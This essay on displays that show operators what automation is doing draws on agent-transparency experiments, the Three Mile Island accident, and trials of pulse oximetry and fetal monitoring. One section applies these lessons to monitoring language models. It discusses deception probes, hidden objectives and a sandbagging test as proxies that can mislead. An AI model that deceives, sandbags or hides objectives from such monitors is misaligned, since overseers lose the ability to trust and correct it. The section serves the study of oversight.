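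*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that participants understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better when the display included the robot's predictions than when it showed only its state and reasoning. Adding uncertainty brought no further improvement. The effects were modest, and the choice of display accounted for roughly 6% to 10% of the variation in comprehension and trust.

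Surprisingly, people understood the robot's reasons better when shown its predictions, but not when shown its reasoning. This may be because the reasoning display named only the robot's main motive, such as saving time, while the prediction showed what the motive led to. A person who sees that a detour will use a lot of fuel can more easily understand why the robot is avoiding it.

Earlier work on supervising an autonomous robot had not found this benefit. *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (2015) tested three levels of information and reported better-calibrated trust without excess workload, but no improvement in situation awareness. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (2015) found that people who received more information reported higher trust, and concluded that such displays help calibrate trust effectively. But a rise in average trust doesn't show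 that people trusted the robot more when it was reliable than when it wasn't.

### A convoy and an hour-old report

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that one extra line of text could undo the benefit of showing an agent's reasoning. Participants guided a convoy of a crewed vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone through a simulated town while watching for threats and answering messages from their commander. An agent called RoboLeader recommended six route changes in each scenario, four of them correct, and participants had to accept or reject each one.

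Each participant saw one of three versions of RoboLeader's message. The shortest only recommended a change to the convoy's path. Another added the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The longest also gave the age of the report behind the recommendation, such as one hour.

In the first experiment, icons on the map showed possible hazards on the current route but nothing about the alternative. Participants who saw the reason for RoboLeader's recommendation accepted significantly fewer bad suggestions than those who saw only the recommendation. They also chose better routes overall, and their workload was no higher. Participants who also saw the age of the report accepted more bad suggestions than those who saw only the reason, and did about as badly as those who saw no reason.

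Wright and colleagues treat these wrong acceptances as a sign of complacency, in which an operator stops checking a system closely enough. But some may have been sensible, because an operator who knows nothing about the alternative route and can't tell good suggestions from bad would be right four times out of six by accepting them all. The researchers say that earlier studies left open whether operators were complacent or recognized that they lacked the information to overrule the agent. A stated reason can help in either case, because it gives the operator a claim to check against the map and the commander's messages.

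Participants' opinions of the displays were a poor guide to which one led to the best decisions. Bhaskara reports that participants who saw the reason without its age made the best decisions but had the lowest trust. Trust was highest among those who saw the longest message. Participants also rated the display with the reason as less usable than either of the others.

In the second experiment, participants saw hazards on both routes, and RoboLeader's reasoning had little effect on complacency, presumably because the map already showed much of what they needed to compare the routes. Those who saw the age of the report did worse again and made faster decisions, which Wright and colleagues interpret as a sign of complacency.

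The effect of the reasoning also depended on how inclined participants were to rely on automation without checking it, which a questionnaire had measured. High and low scorers did about equally well without any reasoning, but low scorers did better than high scorers when reasoning was shown. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* suggests that this gap came more from harm to the high scorers than from any benefit to the low scorers. People who don't want to check a decision may use an explanation as an excuse not to.

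### Why a fuller display can make decisions worse

Extra information never makes an ideal reader's decisions worse, so when a fuller display leads to worse decisions, the cause must be the time it takes to read or how the reader uses the information.

The age of a report is easy to misread. Fog reported an hour ago may have since cleared or spread. To interpret the report's age, an operator would need to know how quickly fog usually clears in that area, which the message didn't include. An operator could also take the added detail as a sign that the agent had been thorough. Both RoboLeader experiments used this one ambiguous item, so they don't show that longer messages are worse in general. Wright and colleagues accept that a clearer addition might have had a different effect.

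Bhaskara's review suggests instead that too much information may overwhelm the operator. This is plausible for someone who is steering a convoy, looking for threats and answering messages at once. But participants didn't report a higher workload with the longer message, and in the second experiment they decided faster. People struggling to absorb more information would probably have slowed down. Workload questionnaires can't rule out overload, though, because someone who gives up on reading a display may find the task no harder.

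In an earlier experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants planned a route for a team of soldiers and a robot, and more detail again helped only up to a point. Participants used the most fuel when the display showed only the routes and their relative costs. They used the least when it added the agent's reasoning, and somewhat more when it also predicted each choice's effect on total supplies. Battery use didn't differ significantly, and participants spent longer at each checkpoint with either of the fuller displays. Ambiguity can't explain every case, because a prediction of total supplies isn't obviously ambiguous in the way an hour-old report is.

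Attention is a more general explanation. The weights of the apartment-price model seem to have distracted people from unusual layouts, and a reader who studies a forecast may likewise give less thought to the choice they have to make. This would also explain why Mercado and colleagues' participants benefited from being shown uncertainty, since a line about fog and speed directed them to the part of the plan they needed to question.

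A designer can test each added item by asking whether some value of it would change what the operator should do. A report's age passes this test only if operators have a rule for using it, such as asking the commander for an update whenever a report is more than 30 minutes old. Without such a rule, the age takes up space and each operator has to decide what it means.

### Showing people what an agent thinks they want

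An agent can also show its partner what it believes about the partner. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested this in an online game with far more participants than the vehicle experiments usually have. The player controls a worker who walks across a grid to one of several numbered stations. The agent controls a fetcher who must bring the right tool, but it has to infer the player's destination from their moves. The pair's score depends on how many steps pass before both are at the station, so the player should choose a short path that makes the goal obvious early.

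The agent keeps a probability for every station. When the player makes a move away from a station, the agent multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If only two stations are possible and each starts at 50%, one move away from station B gives

$$P(A)=\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.05\times 0.5}\approx 0.952$$

The agent commits to a station when the station's probability exceeds 0.95, so in this case a single move is enough. When several stations remain equally likely, the fetcher moves in a direction that suits all of them, or waits if no such direction exists.

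Amitai and colleagues recruited 313 people and analyzed the results of 279, after excluding outliers and people who had incomplete data or failed attention checks. One group always saw which stations the agent still considered possible, another could see them by clicking a button, and a third never saw them. Everyone played four scenarios of increasing difficulty, three times each.

The display made no measurable difference to the number of steps (F = 0.036, p = 0.965) or the time taken (F = 0.075, p = 0.928). An F value compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and is around 1 when there is no effect. If the groups were about equal in size, the study had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a moderate difference of 0.4 standard deviations between any two of them, but it could have missed a smaller benefit.

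Workload didn't increase either, so overload is an unlikely explanation. The display may have given players little information that would change their moves. A player already knows which station they want and can watch the fetcher to see whether it has identified the right one. Walking directly and unambiguously towards the station is also a good strategy whether or not the agent's beliefs are visible. Players who clicked the button more often did no better, which fits this explanation, although players who were struggling may have clicked more.

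The paper's title claims that sharing beliefs boosted people's perception of collaboration, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on performance. Satisfaction scores didn't differ significantly between groups (p = 0.11). The claim is based on written comments, which the researchers analyzed with ChatGPT and the first author then checked. In these comments, 49% of people who always saw the agent's beliefs described deliberately trying to influence the fetcher, and 36% of those who never saw them said its behavior confused them. The display probably helped some players understand their partner, but this understanding didn't reduce the number of steps taken.

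Amitai and colleagues cite two experiments in which a robot or AI agent shared its intentions, one by Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues and the other by Le Guillou and colleagues. In both, people trusted their partner more, but the team performed no better. Mercado and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had to make a decision whose right answer could change depending on the agent's reasoning and uncertainty.

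### How far the results reach

Bhaskara's review covers five studies that varied how much an agent revealed. The table summarizes what they found as the display showed more. Several studies measured more than one outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance and rejection | 3 | Reasoning generally helped, and uncertainty sometimes helped further |
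| Supplies used on a route | 1 | Reasoning saved fuel in one experiment, but predictions lost part of the saving |
| Response time | 3 | Longer in one experiment |
| Situation awareness | 1 | Best with predictions, with no further gain from uncertainty |
| Trust | 3 | Inconsistent |
| Usability | 3 | Inconsistent |
| Workload | 3 | No significant change |

Adding an agent's reasoning to its recommendation produced the most consistent benefit. The effect of adding more information depended on what the researchers added. The studies call their fullest display "high" or "level 3", but the added item was uncertainty in Mercado and colleagues' study and the age of a report in Wright and colleagues' study. An average across the five studies would therefore be of little use in deciding whether to show any particular item.

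The lack of a significant change in workload is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. Helldin and colleagues did find an increase in workload. It would be safer to say that a fuller display doesn't necessarily make an operator's work harder.

Bhaskara also points out that the studies seldom tested the model's proposed mechanism, in which a display gives operators an accurate picture of the agent, so they rely on it appropriately and perform better. Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness, and none directly measured how accurately people understood the agent. A display could instead improve decisions just by slowing people down or reminding them that the agent can be wrong. Chen, who led the development of the model, was an author of most of the studies, so tests by independent groups would be valuable.

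Results from students may understate or overstate the benefits for trained operators. An expert can interpret "it is uncertain how fog will affect speed" better than a student can, and so might gain more from it. But an expert might also have thought of the fog already, and so gain less. The icing experiments avoid this problem because their participants were pilots, and those in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment were instructors.

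Short simulations can't show how operators use the display once it becomes routine. Participants who have just read the instructions expect the agent to make mistakes, and they see several within an hour or two. An operator who works with a reliable agent for a year may see very few and could gradually stop reading its uncertainty. To test this properly, researchers would need to follow the same operators for months and count how many planted errors they still caught.

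Experiments with working professionals are practical. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three studies of licensed operating crews in full-scale nuclear power plant simulators. The displays showed what the plant's automation was doing, from individual controllers and safety interlocks to a system that carried out whole operating procedures.

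## The Three Mile Island control room and the displays that followed

The second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on March 28, 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes it as the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, though the small releases of radiation had no detectable effect on health. The President's Commission on the Accident at TMI, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident could have remained a minor inconvenience if the operators had noticed that one valve was stuck open or had left the emergency pumps running.

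The water around the reactor's fuel had to stay under high pressure, normally 2,155 pounds per square inch, so that it didn't boil. A tank called the pressurizer, which held water with steam above it, controlled the pressure. A relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too high. If the reactor lost water, two emergency pumps could add about 1,000 gallons a minute.

At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators began to stop. The reactor's water heated up and expanded, the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically eight seconds after the first pump stopped. Up to this point, the plant was working as designed. The table lists the readings and decisions that came next, as the Commission reconstructed them.

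| Time | What the instruments showed | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds in | The power that held the relief valve open was off | Assumed that the valve had closed |
| 48 seconds | Water level in the pressurizer rising, pressure falling | Continued adding water with an ordinary pump |
| 2 minutes | Pressure dropping sharply, emergency pumps starting automatically | Watched the level, which was still rising |
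| 4 to 5 minutes | Level still rising | Stopped one emergency pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
| 5 to 6 minutes | Level rising further as water in the reactor began to boil | Began draining water from the system |
| 4:11 a.m. | High water in the sump of the reactor building | Later stopped the sump pumps |
| 4:20 | Neutron count above normal, building getting hotter | Turned on the building's fans and cooling |
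| Soon after 5:00 | Main coolant pumps shaking violently | Turned off two at 5:14 and two at 5:41 |
| 6:22 | Relief valve still apparently closed | Closed the backup valve behind it |

By 6:48, as much as two thirds of the 12-foot core may have been above the water. The operators didn't restore a sustained emergency flow until 8:26, and the pumps probably took until about 10:30 to cover the core again.

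About 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes, or 320 gallons a minute. The emergency pumps could have replaced three times as much. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that leaving the pumps at full flow would have prevented damage to the core even with the valve stuck open. The decision to cut the flow therefore mattered most, and the operators based it on the pressurizer level.

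### A lamp wired to the control signal

The relief-valve lamp showed whether the control system had signalled the valve to close, not whether the valve had closed. The signal and the valve's position differ only in the rare case when the valve sticks, which is when an operator most needs to know its position.

A hypothetical calculation shows how such a lamp can be worse than no lamp. Suppose the valve sticks open once in every 50 times it opens. The lamp gives the same reading whether or not the valve sticks, so an operator who understands the wiring still thinks there is a 2% chance that it is open. The operator then finds that the drain pipe below the valve is hot. If the pipe is hot 95% of the time when the valve is open and 30% of the time when it is closed, the chance that the valve is open becomes

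$$\frac{0.02\times 0.95}{0.02\times 0.95+0.98\times 0.30}\approx 6\%$$

A 6% chance that the valve is open is more than enough reason to close a backup valve, since closing it does little harm and losing the reactor's water could destroy the core. But an operator who takes the lamp as proof that the valve is closed starts from 0% instead of 2%, and no pipe temperature can raise that estimate.

The operators at Three Mile Island reasoned much like this. The Commission found that they relied on the lamp and "did not heed other indications". Nobody can know whether they would have closed the backup valve sooner without the lamp, because they had other reasons to discount the pipe's temperature. One emergency procedure said that 200°F indicated an open relief valve, and another said to close the backup valve at 130°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor,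 William Zewe, remembered earlier readings of just over 200°F. He also expected the pipe to stay hot for a while after the valve had opened normally. This explanation became less plausible as time passed, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F.

### An accurate gauge and a wrong inference

The pressurizer gauge correctly measured the water in the pressurizer. The operators used it to judge how much water was in the whole system, which normally works because the reactor vessel is full. According to the NRC, that was also why the vessel had no water-level gauge.

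The inference failed once water was escaping from the top of the pressurizer and the water in the reactor was boiling. Steam takes up much more space than the water it comes from, so it pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer. The water level there rose while the reactor was losing water.

The operators' training made this mistake more likely. Instructors had taught them never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, because that makes the pressure hard to control and might damage the system. Edward Frederick, who cut back the emergency flow, told the Commission that the rapidly rising level had made him think the flow was excessive. He was following the rule correctly, given what he thought the gauge meant.

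The pressure reading contradicted this interpretation, because the pressure should not have kept falling with so much water apparently in the system. George Kunder, a superintendent who arrived at about 4:45, said he had never seen the level so high with the pressure so low. The crew had not seen this combination before either, though each reading was familiar on its own.

A better reading for this accident combines pressure with temperature. The margin to boiling is

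$$\text{margin} = T_{\text{boil}}(p)-T$$

where $T$ is the water's temperature and $T_{\text{boil}}(p)$ is its boiling point at pressure $p$. At the reactor's normal pressure, water boils at about 647°F, so water at 580°F has a margin of 67 degrees. If the pressure falls to 1,200 pounds per square inch, the boiling point falls to about 568°F and the same water boils, although its temperature hasn't changed. An operator could work this out from the pressure, the temperature and a table of boiling points, but would first need to suspect that boiling was the problem.

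### Warnings among a hundred alarms

More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, the other operator at the panel, told the Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The firm that designed the plant had recognized the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. Hospital staff have a similar problem with bedside monitors.

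Several other readings were hard to use. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, some instruments went off scale, and the printer that logged alarms fell behind and then jammed. Two lights showed that closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. Faust found the closed valves after eight minutes. The delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but it distracted the crew from the relief valve.

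The operators noticed some of the clearest signs of a leak. Frederick learned by telephone that there was more than six feet of water in the building's sump, and the control room computer confirmed it. He didn't know where the water came from, so he recommended turning off the sump pumps to avoid sending possibly radioactive water to another building. This was sensible, but it didn't address the leak. That afternoon, hydrogen exploded inside the reactor building and a chart recorded the jump in pressure. Staff thought the jump might be an instrument fault, and nobody recognized it as an explosion until late the next day.

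The displays were one of several causes of the accident. The Commission also criticized the operators' training, the plant's procedures, and the failure to pass on earlier warnings. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps. The incident did no serious harm because the reactor was at only 9% power and the operators closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. Both the manufacturer and the NRC investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do. A crew that had studied Davis-Besse might have recognized the pattern at Three Mile Island, even with the same gauges.

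### The safety parameter display system

After the accident, American regulators required plants to show operators the relief valve's actual position, using either a sensor on the valve or a measurement of flow in its discharge pipe. They also required an instrument showing how close the reactor coolant was to boiling. Before these changes, operators had to infer both.

A third requirement, the safety parameter display system, mostly gathered existing readings in one place. *A history and overview of the safety parameter display system concept* describes it as a detection aid that gives operators an integrated overview of the plant's significant measurements. According to *Safety parameter display systems*, a retrospective in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, it was meant to help operators judge the plant's safety status quickly and reliably. The NRC approved the system for all nuclear plants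 in November 1980 and clarified the requirements in December 1982.

Some plants' systems were too unreliable to use. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 86-10* describes a survey of six plants, three of which had serious problems keeping the display available. Some systems broke down, while others showed invalid data and operators "justifiably" avoided them. At one plant, someone told the inspectors that the system had never run for 24 hours without a failure. The plants kept no records of the displays' performance, so the inspectors relied on such accounts. NRC staff later evaluated the display at 57 reactor units and found that a large percentage of the designs didn't meet the requirements.

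A working display can also make operators worse at handling a fault. *Interactive Simulator Evaluation for CRT-Generated Displays* (Blackman and Gilmore, 1984) tested four displays with 20 current or former operators of a test reactor in Idaho. The displays showed the plant's main readings as a star, bars, meters or a map of pressure against temperature. Each operator used a touch-screen control panel to deal with six simulated faults, such as a ruptured steam-generator tube or the loss of the main water supply. Some had one of the four displays beside the panel, and others had only the panel.

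Blackman and Gilmore measured how far important readings went beyond their limits, how long they stayed there, and how well the operators' actions matched a prepared tree of correct responses. Operators with only the control panel did better than those who also had the extra display. The display may have divided the second group's attention, and they had little experience with it, but the experiment didn't identify the cause.

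This doesn't show that real control rooms were better off without the system. The touch-screen panel already put all the necessary readings and controls on one screen, so it was a kind of safety parameter display, as Blackman and Gilmore point out. A real control room spread them over many panels, where a summary would save more searching. The 20 operators were also split into five groups, with only about four people in each. Still, the summary took operators time to read and gave them no new information, because the readings were already in view. Blackman and Gilmore concluded that such displays need thorough operational testing before control rooms rely on them.

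### Displays of physical relations

Ecological interfaces, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, show the physical relations that govern a plant as well as gathering its readings on one screen. Where an ordinary display might show the temperature and flow at each end of a pipe as four numbers, an ecological display could show the heat entering and leaving as two bars that should be the same length. A leak or a blocked pipe would then appear as a mismatch, even if nobody had foreseen that fault or written an alarm for it.

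Many laboratory studies have found benefits from ecological displays, but their participants were often students working with simplified plants. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports a more realistic test, with six licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of the type of reactor they operated. The test compared ecological displays with a computer version of the plant's original wall panels, and with an improved version that added small trend graphs and other graphics. The alarms were the same in all three conditions.

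Each crew worked through six scenarios, three with faults that the plant's procedures covered and three with faults that they didn't. An expert gave the operators points for taking the right actions in two phases, the five to ten minutes before the first alarm and the 30 to 40 minutes after it. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the analysis used only the turbine operators' scores.

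| Type of fault | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by procedures | No clear advantage | No clear advantage |
| Not covered by procedures | Ecological displays clearly better | No clear advantage |

The displays made no significant difference overall (p = 0.41). They helped only when operators were watching for an unplanned fault, and this combination of display, fault and phase accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores (p = 0.02). Lau and colleagues had expected the displays to help most with unplanned faults, but the theory also predicted a benefit after the alarm, when operators had to solve the problem.

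The one positive result rests on six scores for each display, one from each crew. Lau and colleagues adjusted the scores for the operators' ratings of their own workload. Since the displays affected workload, the adjusted figures don't measure a display's whole effect. The expert presumably knew which display each crew was using, which could have influenced the scoring. Still, the finding makes sense, because before an alarm operators have to spot the problem themselves, and they can see when a physical relation is broken. Afterwards, the alarm directs all of them to the fault, whichever display they have.

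That limits what the result implies about Three Mile Island. Alarms there began almost at once, and the crew spent the next two hours trying to explain them. In the experiment, the ecological displays gave no measurable advantage during that phase. A drawing of the water entering and leaving the reactor might have revealed the leak, but the experiment gives no direct evidence that a crew under that kind of pressure would have used it.

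### Valve position in a language model

Three Mile Island partly supports Viégas and Wattenberg's case for giving neural networks instruments, because the operators had no reading of the water level in the core, and one could have helped them. But the accident also shows that a designer has to know how a reading relates to the condition the operator cares about, and when it stops being a reliable guide to that condition.

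Like the relief-valve lamp, some displays for AI agents show the action taken but not its result. In the failed pizza order with Magentic-UI, the log recorded the agent's actions but not what was in the cart. This is as simple to fix as adding a sensor to the valve, because the harness can read the cart after each action and display its contents.

Facts about the model itself are harder to measure. The table lists what an operator might want to know, a reading that might stand in for it, and the closest thing to a direct measurement.

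| What the operator wants to know | Possible proxy | Direct measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an action worked | Log of the agent's commands | Read the file, cart or database afterwards |
| How full the context window is | The model's own estimate | The harness's token count |
| Whether an answer is correct | The model's stated confidence | Check the answer, where a check exists |
| What led to an answer | The model's written reasoning | Partial: change the activations and see whether the answer changes |
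| Whether the model has a hidden objective | A probe's score, or text generated from activations | None, except in models where researchers planted the objective |

A probe resembles the pressurizer gauge more than the lamp. It reads the activations exactly, but the operator uses them to infer something else, such as deception. The inference may hold in the cases researchers used to build the probe and fail elsewhere, as it sometimes did with TalkTuner's real users and with the harmless models in the UK sandbagging test.

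The nuclear engineers could use the physics of boiling water to explain why their gauge had misled the operators. They knew that the level in the pressurizer would stop tracking the water in the reactor once steam formed, and which two measurements would show when that was about to happen. AI developers have no such theory for predicting when a deception probe will stop tracking deception, and they have not agreed on a quantity inside a model that a better sensor could measure instead.

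Developers can test a probe on models with planted objectives, much as an engineer can check a gauge against a tank whose contents are known. These tests are useful, but a fault that arises in ordinary training may look different in the activations from one that researchers planted. Similarly, the pressurizer gauge had worked well in the conditions operators usually saw, but it misled them during the accident.

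Until a direct measurement exists, a designer can at least label the proxy accurately. The label "close signal sent" would have described the lamp at Three Mile Island correctly and given the operators a reason to check the pipe. For a probe, "similar to the deceptive examples used in training" is more accurate than "deceptive", and a low score should not be labeled "honest".

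## Hospital monitors tested in randomized trials

Doctors see enough patients to test directly whether a monitor prevents harm. They can randomly assign thousands of people to care with or without the monitor and then count the complications and deaths. The result reflects every step from the reading to the outcome, including the treatment that the reading leads to. Nuclear accidents are too rare to test directly whether a display prevents them.

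### Oxygen readings during and after surgery

A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. A reading below 90% counts as hypoxemia, or low blood oxygen. Staff can respond at once by giving oxygen, clearing the airway or checking the breathing tube.

*Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014), a Cochrane systematic review, covers five trials with 22,992 patients. The largest, a Danish trial by Moller and colleagues published in 1993, included 20,802 surgical patients. For planned operations, the researchers randomized operating rooms instead of individual patients. Staff in one group used an oximeter from the time the patient entered the operating room until the patient left the recovery room, while staff in the other group worked without one.

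| | With oximeter | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Staff detected hypoxemia | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| More than 3 liters of oxygen a minute in the recovery room | 6.5% | 2.8% |
| Left the recovery room with an order for extra oxygen | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| One or more complications after surgery | 10% | 9.4% |
| Died in hospital | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Median hospital stay | 5 days | 5 days |

Staff with an oximeter detected hypoxemia in 20 times as many patients as staff without one. They also gave more patients naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids, such as slowed breathing. But the numbers of complications and deaths were about the same in both groups.

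The first row of the table shows how often staff detected hypoxemia, not whether the oximeter made it less common. Staff without an oximeter had to notice hypoxemia from the patient's condition or a blood test, and they probably missed most cases. In two smaller trials, with 235 patients in total, researchers avoided this bias by attaching oximeters to every patient but hiding the readings from the staff treating the control group.

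In one of these trials, 7 of 15 heart surgery patients whose readings were hidden had drops in oxygen that staff didn't notice, compared with none when staff could see the readings. In the other trial, hypoxemia in the recovery room was 1.5 to 3 times less common with the display. Staff therefore acted on the readings and corrected the low oxygen.

An oximeter works well in this narrow sense because the response is quick and its effect appears on the same screen. A continuous glucose monitor works similarly for people with diabetes, who can see a low reading, eat sugar and watch the number rise. But a better reading is only a step toward preventing harm to the patient, and most of the short drops in oxygen that the Danish staff corrected would probably have done no lasting harm. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that raising a patient's oxygen from marginal to satisfactory probably makes no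 difference to the outcome.

The anesthesiologists in the Danish trial had a more favorable impression of oximeters. In a questionnaire, 18% said that an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event or complication, and 80% felt more secure using one. They could see the low reading and their own response to it, but not what would have happened to the patient without the oximeter. Reviews of past accidents have the same weakness. In one analysis of insurance claims over breathing problems under anesthesia, reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented 72% of the bad outcomes, but they had no control group and already knew that each case had ended badly.

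### Whether the oximetry trials were large enough

The Danish trial had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complications from 9.5% to 8%. A calculation that uses the rounded rates and treats patients as independent gives a 95% interval for the oximeter's effect, from a reduction of about 0.2 percentage points in the complication rate to an increase of 1.4 points. With the oximeter, staff detected hypoxemia in an extra 7.5% of patients, so a 0.2-point reduction would mean that about 3 in 100 of these extra detections prevented a complication. A much larger benefit is unlikely, at least in hospitals like these.

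It is far less informative about deaths. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries*, a cost-effectiveness analysis, points out that deaths around the time of surgery are so rare that no randomized trial has been large enough to show whether oximetry prevents them. The Danish figures illustrate the difficulty. The researchers classified only seven deaths as possibly related to the anesthetic, three with the oximeter and four without. That is about one in 3,000 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a device that halved this rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, a trial would need this many patients in each group:

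$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 140{,}000$$

That is 280,000 patients in total, more than 13 times as many as in the Danish trial. The oximeter may occasionally save a life, but the Danish trial would not have shown it.

The trial also recorded fewer cases of myocardial ischemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle) during anesthesia, with 12 in the oximeter group and 26 in the group without it. This difference was statistically significant, but the researchers compared many outcomes, and one such difference could easily arise by chance. Rates of heart and circulatory complications after surgery were similar in the two groups.

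A third trial, of 1,219 patients recovering from heart or chest surgery, illustrates how a benefit can be missed when only the total is considered. Patients had either continuous oximetry or readings only when staff wanted them.

| | Continuous (589 patients) | As needed (630 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to intensive care for lung problems | 8 | 27 |
| Moved to intensive care for other reasons | 32 | 26 |
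| Died in hospital | 14 | 14 |

Patients with continuous oximeter readings were transferred to intensive care far less often for lung problems, which an oximeter should help staff catch early. There was no clear difference in transfers overall. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the monitor may have made nurses more vigilant in general, leading them to send more patients to intensive care for other reasons. Some of those extra transfers may have been good decisions and others unnecessary.

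All five trials took place in American and Danish hospitals with high standards of care, where trained staff also watched the patients without an oximeter. The trials therefore measured what a display adds to good care, and the benefit could be greater where staff and equipment are scarcer. *Adoption, Impact, and Economic Considerations of Pulse Oximetry and Oxygen Systems*, a review of surgery in Africa, links reliable oximetry and oxygen supplies to fewer complications. But it relies largely on observational studies, in which hospitals with oximeters may also be better in other ways, and it acknowledges that its evidence is biased. *Pulse Oximetry*, another review, states that oximeters reduce complications and deaths after surgery, which the randomized trials don't support.

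New trials are unlikely to settle whether the oximeter benefits patients, because the World Health Organization's surgical checklist already includes it and many anesthesiologists won't work without one. Requiring it may be reasonable even without proof of benefit, since the device is painless and an undetected error with the breathing tube can kill.

### Continuous monitoring of the fetal heart

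Midwives and doctors monitor a baby's heart during labor because an abnormal rhythm can be a sign that the baby is short of oxygen. They can listen with a stethoscope or a hand-held ultrasound device, usually every 15 minutes at first and every 5 minutes later in labor. Or they can use a cardiotocograph (CTG), which continuously records the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions on a paper trace.

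A CTG trace is much harder to interpret than an oxygen percentage. The reader has to judge the baseline heart rate, its variability, and the shape and timing of each dip relative to the contractions. Two professionals often interpret the same trace differently, and the same professional may interpret it differently on another day. The main response is to deliver the baby by cesarean section or with instruments such as forceps, which is much more serious than giving oxygen.

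*Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* (Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues, 2017) combined 12 trials that compared continuous CTG with listening to the baby's heartbeat at intervals in more than 33,000 women. Not every trial measured every outcome. In the table, a relative risk of 1 means no difference, and a figure above 1 means the event was more common with continuous CTG.

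| Outcome | Relative risk (95% interval) | Rate per 1,000, listening → continuous CTG |
|---|---|---|
| Cesarean section | 1.63 (1.29 to 2.07) | 36 → 59 |
| Delivery with instruments | 1.15 (1.01 to 1.33) | 102 → 118 |
| Seizures in the newborn | 0.50 (0.31 to 0.80) | 3 → 1 |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.75 (0.84 to 3.63) | 3 → 4 |
| Death of the baby around birth | 0.86 (0.59 to 1.24) | 3 → 3 |

Continuous monitoring changed what doctors did and halved the rate of seizures. It had no clear effect on deaths or cerebral palsy, which hospitals had mainly hoped to prevent when they introduced it.

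Alfirevic and colleagues estimate that 667 women would need continuous monitoring to prevent one baby from having a seizure. Monitoring those women would also lead to about 15 extra cesareans if the cesarean rate with intermittent listening were 3.6%, as in these trials, or about 61 if it were a more typical 15%. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how harmful the seizures and cesareans are, and nobody knows the long-term effects of the seizures that monitoring prevents. In the Dublin trial, the largest with long-term results, fewer babies had seizures with continuous monitoring, but the rate of cerebral palsy was about the same, at 0.18% with it and 0.15% without it.

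The apparent increase in cerebral palsy in the table is weak evidence of harm. It comes mostly from a small trial of very premature babies in Seattle, in which 19.5% of those with continuous CTG developed cerebral palsy, compared with 7.7% of the others. The researchers checked only 173 babies for cerebral palsy, and the trial's other results were almost identical in the two groups.

The trials were also too small to show whether continuous CTG affects the risk of death. The interval in the table runs from a reduction of about 40% to an increase of about 24%. Alfirevic and colleagues calculate that a trial would need more than 50,000 women to test whether continuous CTG prevents one death in every 1,000 births. Events before labor cause most cases of cerebral palsy, so even a perfect monitor during labor, followed by a perfect response, would prevent only a few.

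Most of the trials date from the 1970s to the early 1990s, and maternity care has changed since then. In the Dublin trial, which dominates many of the results, every woman had her own midwife throughout labor. A midwife looking after several women cannot listen as reliably, so the advantage of continuous CTG might be greater on a busy ward. Equipment and training have also improved, although Alfirevic and colleagues found no substantial clinical benefit from most newer technology, including software that helps interpret the trace.

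No trial compared continuous cardiotocography (CTG) with no monitoring at all, so the results only show how a fuller display compares with a simpler one. One trial of 4,044 women made an even narrower comparison, between continuous and intermittent CTG. Cesarean rates and the babies' condition did not clearly differ between the two groups.

### False warnings and tired staff

Some CTG patterns are more common in babies who later have cerebral palsy, but they predict it poorly. Alfirevic and colleagues cite a false-positive rate of 99.8% even for traces with repeated late dips in heart rate or reduced variability. If that rate is the share of warnings that are false, about 499 of every 500 babies with these patterns won't have cerebral palsy. The warning has the same weakness as the alarm that was worthless when only 1% of an agent's runs were bad, because cerebral palsy is also rare.

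A doctor who sees such a trace still has a reason to operate, because failing to act on a true warning could leave a child disabled, while an unnecessary cesarean usually looks like a successful delivery. Alfirevic and colleagues also cite research in which maternity staff regarded the trace as proof of the baby's condition that would protect them from criticism and lawsuits, though they recognized that it could give them a false sense of security. A display that creates a permanent record may therefore change decisions partly because someone might examine the record later.

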